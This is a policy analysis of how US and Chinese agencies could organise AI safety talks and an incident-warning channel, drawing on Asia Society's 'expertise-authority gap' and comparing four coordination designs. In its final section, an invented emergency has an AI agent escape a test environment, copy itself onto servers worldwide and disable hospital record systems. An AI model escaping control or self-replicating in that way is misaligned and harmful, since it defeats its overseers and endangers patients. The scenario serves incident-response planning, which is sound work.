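The security agencies know most about hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, has strong AI expertise and great influence. Its director also commands the military's cyber forces. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House and has tried to make his office the lead agency on frontier models. Asia Society doubts that the office suits that role, because it concentrates on network defence and has less influence than the Treasury or the NSA.

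The Energy Department is easy to overlook. Its nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. By mid-2026, no other part of the government had regularly run classified tests of frontier models. The department and Anthropic also built a filter to catch dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers.

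The Pentagon decides how American forces use AI, so it would have to carry out the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. A Chinese general who wanted to know what Bessent meant by a "major military operation" would need an answer from the Pentagon.

The State Department's arms control bureau also works on new technologies and escalation risk. Asia Society considers it the natural choice to handle any arms control part of the AI talks. But the department's special envoy for emerging technology, who helped lead the 2024 Geneva talks, had no successor after the change of administration.

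On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a joint process for several of these agencies to test frontier models. National security agencies lead it, in coordination with CAISI. They measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but does not require it. Asia Society worries that a process built around cyber defence could miss other dangers, such as biological weapons or a model that its developer cannot control.

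The benchmark is classified because a public threshold could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. The secrecy is sensible but may complicate the talks with Beijing. Before the September meeting, Triolo, the industry analyst, expected the two sides to begin with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). American officials will find it hard to agree on a definition with China if they cannot disclose their own threshold. Perhaps they could describe the kinds of ability that worry them and keep the scores secret.

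The order also left open who decides in an emergency. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export law, which is compulsory, to restrict Fable 5.

### The Chinese ministries

Authority over AI is just as scattered in Beijing, partly by design. Asia Society believes Xi has divided the subject among senior leaders so that none of them controls all of it.

| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
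| Cyberspace Administration | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large models |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding; has sent a vice minister to international AI safety meetings |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including data centres and chips |
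| Commerce Ministry | Trade talks and export controls |
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China at the UN and in other talks on AI governance |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the security of company networks |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and threats to the state |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI |

He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Communist Party. He oversees finance and trade with the United States and has allies in the planning commission, but most of the bodies in the table answer to other people. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks above him, is responsible for technology policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a seat on the party commission that supervises the Cyberspace Administration. He Lifeng can take an AI agreement to Xi, but would then depend on his colleagues to carry it out.

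China's Foreign Ministry has a wide public role but little power at home. Asia Society writes that the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct other ministries, and relies on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua University. An American diplomat who agreed on a text with the ministry might later learn that the Cyberspace Administration or the army had never accepted it.

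China's Foreign and Commerce ministries have both made public statements about the AI dialogue with the United States. In May the Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 24 September Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the first dialogue had taken place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. He also promised close communication with Washington on follow-up work through the same mechanism, but did not say whether that work included AI.

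Xi and Trump formalized the dialogue a day or so later, and could have moved it elsewhere. But in the sentences that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes, neither government says which agency will run the dialogue or the incident channel.

China's Commerce Ministry has some claim to speak on AI. It and the science ministry have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to reduce the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports.

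### Offices without counterparts

An office in one capital often has no counterpart with the same powers in the other. CAISI's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutes unveiled in February 2025. CAISI is a government agency that tests models, while CnAISDA is a network of existing research bodies that does no testing itself, although some members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would complicate cooperation with it.

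Scientists can still compare test methods despite this mismatch, since neither CAISI nor CnAISDA can bind its government. The mismatch matters more once the two sides want to act on the results. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to delay any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The Cyberspace Administration could refuse to register a Chinese service that used such a model, though that might not stop the developer from posting the weights online. CAISI could only advise an American company to wait. If the company refused, Commerce might have to use export law again, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask which American official could guarantee the delay.

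American and Chinese legal powers are most alike in export controls. The US Commerce Department has already used them to restrict an American model, and China's Ministry of Commerce now wants to use them on AI technologies. Officials from the two ministries could usefully compare which models they would restrict and why, but they would struggle to avoid discussing chips, which Washington has excluded from the AI talks.

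The agencies that know most about AI-assisted hacking also have rough equivalents in each country, but their job is to hack the other one. Asia Society therefore advises against including the NSA in the first stages of the dialogue. Chinese intelligence officers would be equally unsuitable.

If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital network, the hospital might call CISA first. The NSA might be able to trace the intrusion, and CAISI could assess the model's capabilities, but Bessent has the relationship with He Lifeng. In Beijing, the police, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry could all claim the case. Unless each government chooses an office in advance to receive warnings, officials could spend the first hours working out whom to call.

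The two governments may find it easier to compare documents than to match up their offices. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It grades risks and covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Asia Society calls it the nearest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. American officials could go through that list with whichever Chinese ministry attends the talks.

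### Asia Society's remedy

Asia Society calls the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and those who have that power cannot judge the tests. The analysis divides the government's work on frontier models into five jobs, and no agency in either capital does all of them: testing the models, reviewing security risks, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and making the final political decision.

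The argument is that mistrust alone does not explain why AI cooperation stalls. Two presidents can endorse an agreement and still get only "a channel, not a process" if no office can evaluate a model, set a threshold for danger, reconcile the economic and security agencies, and make sure everyone follows through.

The incident channel fits this description well. The leaders agreed on it quickly, but by mid-November their governments had still not published a threshold for using it. The delay could also mean that one or both sides prefer to keep their obligations vague, which a better-organised bureaucracy would not change.

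The Geneva talks are weaker evidence. Asia Society says the 2024 channel ended with the change of administration primarily because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, rather than institutions with technical skill and authority. But the American team included technical experts, and the dispute over chips or Trump's different views on AI safety could have ended the channel no matter who ran it.

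The gap is also narrower in some places than the term suggests. Lutnick supervises both CAISI and the export control officials, and could order them to work together. The Energy Department has its own testers and is legally responsible for nuclear weapons secrets. On those subjects, the government needs to decide to use its existing institutions more than it needs a new one.

Asia Society proposes a flexible arrangement with several layers, which it expects to take at least one to two years to emerge:

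- Expert bodies in both countries would compare how they evaluate models.
- Security and diplomatic institutions would supervise them and provide political authority.
- The governments would agree on narrow confidence-building measures, meaning small steps that reduce suspicion, beginning with cybersecurity and biological misuse.

If the first talks went well, later ones might cover loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. Companies would also contribute, since small teams at the leading laboratories know frontier models best. David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March 2026, and Asia Society would like Trump to appoint a successor to connect the agencies with industry and foreign governments. It also hopes Beijing will concentrate testing in a few stronger members of CnAISDA.

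Asia Society also wants American officials to get to know Chinese safety researchers, whom they have mostly neglected. Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao have no authority to negotiate, but people like them may supply the technical knowledge and trust that an official channel needs. If Zeng joined the Chinese delegation, that would suggest Beijing wanted a technical conversation.

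This plan is realistic because it requires neither a treaty nor a single all-powerful AI agency, and the existing dialogue could become its political layer. Its choice of first subjects is less certain. The summary includes cybersecurity, but the analysis later calls it particularly sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure and theft of American technology. Chemical, biological and nuclear risks seem a better choice. The analysis suggests they may be the easiest early subject, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. The Energy Department already has methods for the nuclear part, though Chinese institutes do not appear to have a comparable way to test models under classified conditions.

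The plan's weak point is the link between its scientific and political layers. Scientists could agree on an excellent test that ministers never use, and only someone with standing among both groups could prevent that. Asia Society proposes an AI adviser for this role, but Trump would have to choose to appoint one.

Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that, before the talks, American officials floated the idea of asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. This would leave the work to the people with the most expertise. But no company can make a competitor comply, and each would have a commercial reason to overlook its own mistakes.

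### AI inside the trade talks

In a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, two people briefed on the plans said the September meeting would be only about AI. A White House official said no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September. In the end, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations.

That arrangement has advantages. Bessent reports to Trump and He Lifeng to Xi, so neither has to get a proposal through several layers of officials before his president sees it. They also talk often. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported that Bessent and Greer spent more than an hour on a video call with He Lifeng in July to prepare for Xi's visit. Trade officials have too much unfinished business to let their meetings lapse as the Geneva channel did, unless the whole relationship breaks down.

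The drawback is that AI becomes one item in a larger bargain. Before the New York meeting, *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to launch talks on AI, trade* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) described the two sides as preparing possible agreements on AI, tariffs and critical minerals for the same summit. The Straits Times reported that in his speech on 10 November, Bessent presented model testing and incident warnings together with Chinese farm purchases and a plan for each side to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods.

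The Trump administration has let its wider relationship with China delay a security measure. According to AsiaOne, by July it had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though officials had flagged them as national security risks. But its new chip rules in November show that it does not always put trade first, and nobody has shown that either government has given up a safety measure for a lower tariff.

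A subtler danger is that the United States makes concessions for a promise worth very little. China gives up almost nothing by making a vague commitment to keep humans in control of AI, because no one can check it, but the commitment looks impressive in a summit announcement. Trade negotiators who need one more achievement before a deadline may accept it in place of something harder to get, such as larger farm purchases or a precise duty to report accidents. The Chinese side could make the same mistake with an American promise.

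The AI talks could also collapse along with the trade talks. AsiaOne reported that the tariff cuts and the fate of the two countries' tariff truce were still undecided after Shenzhen, and that Trump and Xi seemed likely to settle them in Miami. If that meeting goes badly, other disputes may crowd out model testing in the talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. A separate AI channel would be only somewhat safer, as Beijing's suspension of climate talks in 2022 showed.

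The absence of technical agencies does more damage, and officials could correct it without moving the talks. AsiaOne reported that, before the September meeting, analysts expected China to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Bessent and Greer could discuss the restrictions as trade policy, but for the first two topics they would need people from CAISI and the security agencies in the room or available to consult.

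Trade ministers are well placed to get a decision from their presidents, but not to define an AI incident. Bessent and He Lifeng could keep the political lead and have specialists meet between trade rounds, on dates that do not depend on the tariff talks. Each government would first have to decide which agencies to send.

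## How the State Department could coordinate the agencies

On 10 November 2026, two members of Trump's cabinet gave different impressions of the AI talks with China. In his New York speech, Bessent spoke of the incident channel and plans to exchange testing methods, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters after a G7 meeting that there had been conversations "at a technical level, but we don't have anything to announce". He called the matter a work in progress, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

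Both men may have been right, since Rubio could have meant that nothing had changed since September. But an allied diplomat who heard only Rubio would have had a much vaguer idea of the talks than one who heard Bessent.

Coordination would consist of some fairly dull jobs:

- agreeing on one American position for each issue and using it in every forum;
- recording what each government promised, where, and in what words;
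- clearing texts, which means that every agency with a stake approves a draft before a foreign government sees it;
- briefing allies before and after talks with China;
- keeping the work going between summits and after officials leave their posts.

The agencies can share one position without using the same text in every negotiation. American diplomats could accept vague wording on incidents in the G20 while asking Beijing for more precise wording. But if Bessent tells He Lifeng that the theft of a model's weights should trigger a warning, American delegates at the OECD should not support a definition of "incident" that leaves theft out.

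The record matters because officials have made promises about AI in many places, and the wording is often unclear. A few entries for 2026 might look like this:

| Promise | Where and when | Wording available | American agency that must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| To warn each other of serious AI incidents | Washington, September | Two texts that largely match | Unknown |
| To keep humans involved in military decisions | Shenzhen, November | Bessent's description, and a more general line from Xi | Pentagon |
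| To rely on existing rules for new technologies where possible | G20 ministers, September | One agreed statement | Commerce and other regulators |

The last column of the first entry is blank because, as EconoTimes pointed out in November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. A full record would also give the Chinese wording and the deadline for any required action.

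Continuity is hardest when a new president takes office. Asia Society observes that much of the leadership of American agencies changes every four years, so agreements that depend on a few people who know each other may not last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor's officials will need fuller records than press releases to work out what China promised.

### Legal power over agreements

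The State Department already has a legal right to see many of these texts. Under the Circular 175 procedure, an American agency needs permission from the secretary of state, or an official acting for the secretary, to negotiate or conclude a binding international agreement. The Commerce Department, for example, would need this permission for a binding agreement with China to exchange test results. The agency normally submits a draft and explains its legal authority to make the agreement. State's lawyers and the affected bureaus and agencies then review the request.

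The Case-Zablocki Act requires agencies to consult the secretary of state before they conclude an international agreement, and requires the State Department to send Congress the text. Congress passed the original act in 1972, after senators discovered that presidents had kept military agreements with several countries secret. The secretary decides whether an arrangement is legally binding, and officials must write down any binding agreement they make orally.

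These powers cover little of today's AI diplomacy because nearly all the promises are non-binding. Congress narrowed this gap with an amendment that took effect in September 2023. Agencies now have 15 days to send State the text of any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect American foreign policy, and State reports these texts to Congress every month. A written US-China arrangement for the incident channel would probably qualify.

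The senior member of either party on the House or Senate foreign affairs committee can also make the law apply to a non-binding text by writing to the secretary. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, might well do so. In September he helped lead an appeal for talks with Beijing, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

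However, the amendment exempts non-binding texts that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authority. If American and Chinese generals turned the Shenzhen understanding into a military document of that kind, the Pentagon might not have to send it to State. If nobody wrote the understanding down, State would have to ask Bessent and the other Americans who were there what the two leaders had agreed.

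The law therefore gives State a good claim to keep the record and the power to delay a binding agreement, but no authority to tell CAISI which models to test or Commerce which chips to restrict.

### Embassies and divided offices

State also has diplomats in most of the world's capitals and at the UN and the OECD, so it can deliver the same message to dozens of governments on the same day. In July 2026, after American efforts to control AI companies' models caused a backlash abroad, Rubio sent diplomats talking points to counter fears of an American "kill switch". The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that the department circulated them worldwide.

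The department has also standardised its vocabulary. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended Trump's term, "super intelligence", to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The cable left legal language and historical records alone. That exception was sensible, because changing the term in legal texts could raise doubts during a negotiation about whether an older agreement on "artificial intelligence" covers "super intelligence".

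Both episodes show that State can communicate a position quickly once someone has decided on it. But neither required several departments to agree on anything difficult, and the cable applied only to State's own communications.

The department's work on AI is split between several offices. Until 2025, its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy brought most of that work together. *Cyber Diplomacy*, testimony from the congressional watchdog GAO, describes the bureau as leading and coordinating foreign policy on cyberspace and digital technologies. The bureau reported to the deputy secretary. It had helped publicise Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and was working on international agreements against spyware, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025).

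In April 2025, Rubio announced that the bureau would move to the department's economic wing, which Cybersecurity Dive called a demotion. The reorganisation also moved the bureau's core cybersecurity team to a new bureau for emerging threats, separating it from the people who handled digital policy and foreign aid. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that this would slow the American response to major hacks. One of them, Chris Painter, a former top cyber diplomat, said other governments had liked having a "one-stop shop" at State.

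The new Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with cyberattacks, space security, threats to critical infrastructure and the misuse of technologies such as AI. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) reports that the bureau will concentrate on adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It has five offices and reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, according to Computer Weekly. JNS's *State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* notes that Anny Vu, the career diplomat who headed the bureau at its launch, had recently been in charge of the American embassy in Beijing.

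Vu's experience is useful for talks with China, but Chinese officials may not want to describe a laboratory accident to the bureau, because its job is to counter Chinese threats. Jacob Helberg, who heads the economic wing, runs the Pax Silica supply-chain group, and Asia Society sees little sign that he has worked much on the governance of frontier models.

A single American proposal on AI incidents could involve the emerging threats bureau, the digital policy staff, the arms control bureau, the East Asia bureau and the missions to the UN and the OECD. Before the State Department can coordinate other agencies, it needs one official who can settle disputes among its own offices. The deputy secretary could do this, or Rubio could revive the post of special envoy for emerging technology.

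State also needs to rebuild some trust with other agencies. In 2019, it told Congress that it planned to create a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technologies, partly to improve coordination with other agencies. But officials from six agencies that worked with State on cyber diplomacy told GAO that State had not told them about the plan or involved them in it.

### Four ways to organise the talks

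The State Department could have a large or a small role in AI talks with China. In the table, "secretariat" means an office that prepares papers and keeps records for a leader from outside that office.

| Design | Who chairs for the United States | Who settles disputes between agencies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State leads with the White House science office | Secretary of state | President, perhaps with help from a council under the vice president | Trump has given the talks to someone else |
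| State and Treasury share the lead | Both secretaries | President | The agenda grows and the two halves drift apart |
| A coordinating group supervises specialist subgroups | Representatives whom the president appoints | Those representatives, then the White House | It needs many specialists and regular Chinese cooperation |
| Treasury or the White House leads and State is the secretariat | Treasury secretary or a White House official | White House | The leader can ignore the secretariat |

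#### State in the lead

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, produced the most detailed plan for State to lead. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. State would lead the dialogue in close coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The two countries would use the meetings to look for joint projects on problems such as disease and natural disasters, and to air complaints about particular uses of technology.

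Each topic would have its own lead agency. The National Institutes of Health would handle health care, for example, and the Energy Department would share responsibility for climate change with the president's climate envoy and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The State Department would run the overall process and set milestones.

The two sides would discuss military AI in a separate dialogue on strategic security, including how they test autonomous weapons and when they would use them. The commission wanted to protect these discussions from other disputes between the two countries, but it admitted that China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade.

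The commission drafted an executive order for a Technology Competitiveness Council to bring the agencies into line at home. The vice president would chair it, most of the cabinet would sit on it, and it would have its own staff. Members would have to make sure their departments cooperated. But the council could not interfere with the departments' existing powers, so a determined Commerce secretary could still have refused to give way until the president decided. The council's main task would have been to write a national technology strategy, and settling arguments about talks with China would have been an extra duty.

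The plan's best idea is to let the agency that knows a subject lead on it while diplomats coordinate the overall effort. The plan is weaker on emergencies because the commission did not include a system for incident warnings. The White House science office may also be the wrong partner today. Asia Society says the office's director, Kratsios, has mostly worked on promoting AI, but his close relations with Helberg might make it easier for their offices to work together.

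*Establishing U.S. Global Leadership in the Era of GenAI*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, also recommends that the secretary of state lead American work on AI abroad at the president's direction. It calls for a foreign policy version of the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law that made the American armed services work together more closely. The comparison suggests that State could not do this alone, since the services changed because Congress forced them to.

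The National Law Review opinion article *The U.S. Must Adopt an "AI Diplomacy Doctrine"* (2026) would also put State in charge, with Commerce responsible for standards and the Pentagon advising on security. The doctrine's main purpose is to persuade other countries to use American AI. Officials competing with China to sell American systems may not be the best people to exchange safety information with Beijing.

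#### State and Treasury together

The United States and China have held talks under shared leadership before. Their Strategic and Economic Dialogue met once a year from 2009 to 2016, alternating between Washington and Beijing. The secretary of state led the strategic half for the United States, and the Treasury secretary led the economic half. At the first meeting, Hillary Clinton's counterpart was Dai Bingguo, a state councillor who outranked China's foreign minister, and Timothy Geithner's was Vice-Premier Wang Qishan.

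This arrangement would suit AI in some ways. Bessent already deals with a vice-premier, as Geithner did, and State could take military questions and the work in multilateral forums, so neither secretary would have to give up the subject. The annual date also gave officials a deadline that did not depend on the two presidents' schedules.

But the dialogue became very large. Washington sent about 200 officials to Beijing in 2010, and in later years the strategic half alone produced lists of more than 100 results, from wildlife trafficking to customs. A narrow promise about AI could easily be overlooked in a list that long.

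The dialogue also did not protect difficult subjects from politics. The two governments set up a small technical working group on cybersecurity, which first met just before the 2013 session. China suspended the group in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, but the main dialogue still went ahead that July. A similar AI dialogue might have the same problem.

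A dispute between the two secretaries would also have to go to the president, because neither could overrule the other. For example, Rubio might want the talks in Miami to cover hidden laboratory accidents, and Bessent might think this would endanger a tariff deal.

#### A coordinating group with specialist subgroups

Godek and Elmgren designed their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue around incidents, which makes it the closest fit for the channel that the two governments have agreed on. It would have four functions:

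1. The two sides would agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. They would regularly share information about risks, incidents and their domestic rules.
3. They would set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. They would consult after an incident and review what had happened.

Each government would appoint representatives to run a coordinating group, a feature borrowed from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Its subgroups would cover military and non-military matters, each with its own lead agencies and organisations. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would take part. Godek and Elmgren propose introducing the dialogue in phases.

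Some military problems would stay outside the new body. If an autonomous drone nearly hit a ship, for example, officers would discuss it in the existing maritime talks or over the telephone line between the defence ministries, once those channels had been adapted to deal with AI.

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The maritime meetings they use as a model are a mixed precedent, because Beijing suspended them for so long. Still, officers eventually resumed those meetings under the same rules, whereas the Geneva AI talks of 2024 left no regular meetings or agreed rules to resume.

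The subgroups would give specialists a reason to meet between summits, which they lack in the present dialogue. Deciding who should lead the coordinating group is harder. If the American representative came from State, Treasury might keep making its own promises in the trade talks. If the representative came from Treasury, someone would still have to tell the allies and the UN missions what the subgroups had agreed.

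Officials would also need to be careful about involving industry, because company engineers might learn about a competitor's accident in the meetings or play down one of their own. Officials could bring the engineers in for particular technical questions and hold the rest of the meeting without them.

#### State as the secretariat

Making the State Department the secretariat would change the current arrangement the least. Bessent would keep the political lead, or Trump could give it to someone at the White House. State would collect each agency's views, circulate drafts, record what the United States and China agreed, and report it to American missions abroad. If Commerce and the Pentagon disagreed over a text, State would write up both options and the White House would choose.

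The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, has traditionally done much of this coordination. The administration cut that staff sharply in May 2025, which strengthens the case for finding people elsewhere to do it.

The danger is that Bessent could make a promise and only then inform the secretariat. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is probably an example of how this could happen. The secretariat could prevent this only if its members were in the meetings, or if Trump ordered every official who discussed AI with China to send State a written account within a day or two.

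This design nevertheless looks the most practical for the rest of Trump's term, because he would not have to take the talks away from an official he trusts. It could also borrow Godek and Elmgren's subgroups. Bessent would approve the agenda, specialists from CAISI, the Energy Department and other agencies would do the technical work, and State would make sure each knew what the others had said.

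### Doubts about State

The first worry is that State lacks people who understand AI. GAO warned that State's cyber bureau might struggle to find enough trained staff, and in July 2025 the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees. SCSP, which supports a leading role for State, also says the department needs more expertise. A diplomat who cannot tell a harmless test result from a dangerous one may pass on a false alarm or overlook a real danger.

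State has handled technical warnings before, though. In 1988 the United States opened its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the counterpart to one in Moscow, in the State Department. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the link between the centers for warnings about cyber incidents too. The American center's staff needed clear forms, secure equipment and a list of experts to call, but they did not have to design missiles or write malware.

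An AI secretariat could work the same way, with perhaps half a dozen engineers on loan from CAISI and the national laboratories. This would not be enough for State to lead the talks on testing, where American officials would have to answer detailed questions from Chinese scientists on the spot.

Another complaint is that State lacks influence with the president, who gave the AI talks to Bessent. But Trump made Secretary of State Rubio acting national security adviser as well in May 2025, and a secretary who holds both jobs can call the other departments to a White House meeting. Arrangements that depend on one person holding two jobs do not last, so the next secretary of state would need a written instruction from the president.

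If State leads, Beijing may send its Foreign Ministry, which has little say over AI at home. Asia Society notes that the ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, and that the talks went badly. Asia Society expects each government's choice of lead office to show how it thinks about the problem. It also doubts that an arms control approach would work for the testing and release of models, because so much commercial money is at stake.

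This is a good reason not to let State run the whole dialogue, but a weaker reason to leave it out, because American diplomats don't have to deal only with the Foreign Ministry. Clinton's counterpart in 2009 outranked the foreign minister, and He Lifeng can bring other ministries to the present talks. The Foreign Ministry also speaks for China at the UN, so someone in Washington has to check that its UN statements match what He Lifeng has told Bessent.

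Diplomats may be useful even in the technical meetings. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers think a proper safety assessment requires access to the model itself. Officials in Washington could easily see a request for such access as an attempt to obtain American technology. A scientist might refuse it, but a diplomat who knew both sides could suggest that each country test its own models using an agreed method.

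### An invented emergency

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment at 2 a.m. Washington time on a Saturday in winter. It copies itself onto rented servers around the world and shuts down other programs to free computing power. Hospitals in Germany and Kenya lose access to their patient records. Five hours later, at 8 p.m. in China, a hospital in Chengdu loses access to its records too.

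The company would lead the first response. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, says that a developer's technical, legal and security teams normally do so, and that government agencies join in serious cases. Washington therefore depends on the company to alert it. California law requires a frontier developer to report such an incident to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which could use up a third of the first three days. Suppose this company calls CAISI after four hours.

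The table shows how the case would unfold under two of the designs. In the first, the subgroups already have duty officers and a message format agreed with Beijing. In the second, Treasury leads with State as its secretariat, and nobody has prepared such a format.

| Job | Coordinating group with subgroups | Treasury leads, State is the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the facts | CAISI questions the company while CISA checks with German and Kenyan experts; they confirm the source by hour 6 | The same agencies report to State, which has a draft by hour 6 and gets it cleared by hour 10 |
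| Warn Beijing | The subgroup's duty officer sends a written warning to a technical office in China at hour 7 | Bessent telephones He Lifeng at hour 10, and the embassy gives the Foreign Ministry a written version |
| Tell allies | State sends the technical facts to Germany and Kenya at hour 7, and to other allies by hour 12 | State sends the cleared text to Germany, Kenya and other allies at hour 10 |
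| Inform the UN | The American mission sends all members a factual letter by hour 48 | The same letter goes out by hour 60, after the White House approves it |

#### The first day

Under the first design, Chinese engineers learn at 10 p.m. on Saturday how the agent gets into a network and how to block it. They can warn other hospitals that night. They also learn from the message that the agent came from an American company, which has not yet stopped every copy.

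Under the second design, the agencies lose four hours to clearance. The company's lawyers do not want the government to name the company, and Pentagon officials want to know whether the agent has reached military networks before anyone tells China about the escape. When Bessent calls, it is 1 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. If He Lifeng's aides wait until 9 a.m. to put the call through, 18 hours will have passed since the escape. The Foreign Ministry will have had the written version all night, but the official on duty may not know which engineers need it.

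But Bessent's call would help prevent retaliation. China's security services may suspect that an American AI agent in a Chinese hospital is a deliberate attack, and a technical office is unlikely to persuade them otherwise. Bessent can explain the incident to He Lifeng, who can take the explanation to Xi. In a real emergency, Washington would want both the call and the faster warning, which protects the other hospitals.

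Germany and Kenya need the warning at least as much as China does, because the agent reached their hospitals first. If German officials learned that Washington had told Beijing hours earlier, they would be furious and would complain to American diplomats at the next meeting of the allied testing network. Under either design, State can avoid this by sending the technical facts to every affected country at the same time. Embassies can also pass information back, since diplomats in Nairobi might learn before anyone in Washington that a fourth hospital system has failed.

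#### The second and third days

By Sunday afternoon in Washington, Chinese officials are asking for the agent's complete activity logs. These would help them find hidden copies, but would also show how the company built and tested the model. Under the first design, the subgroup works out which parts the Chinese engineers need, and the two appointed representatives decide only what it cannot settle. Under the second, State gives Bessent a one-page list of the choices, and if Commerce objects, the White House decides. That could take most of a day, but officials would be more likely to notice a bad decision.

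The letter to the UN should be short and state when the incident began, which countries it has affected, how to recognise the agent and whom to contact. An American request for a Security Council resolution would achieve little while engineers were still looking for copies of the agent. Trump's dislike of global AI rules need not prevent the US from sending a factual notice that asks nothing of other governments.

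The World Health Organization would be the natural body to advise hospitals, but the United States has left it. Washington could send technical advice to the organization anyway, or ask Germany or Kenya to present it to the other members. In that case, the State Department would have to work out which health ministries had received the advice.

By hour 72, on Tuesday, the company has shut down the last known copy. Under the first design, the two governments have a procedure for reviewing what happened, and officials set a date. Under the second, Bessent and He Lifeng have to agree to hold a review, and that may have to wait for the next trade round. The State Department records China's request for the logs, what the United States sent, and anything either side promised to do next time.

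Most of the difference between the two timetables comes from waiting for clearance, and Washington could remove that delay without changing who leads the talks. Agencies could approve a blank warning form in advance. Trump could authorise a duty officer to fill in the confirmed facts and send the form to Beijing and the other affected governments without waiting for a minister. Bessent would make his call afterwards, when He Lifeng's engineers already knew what to look for.
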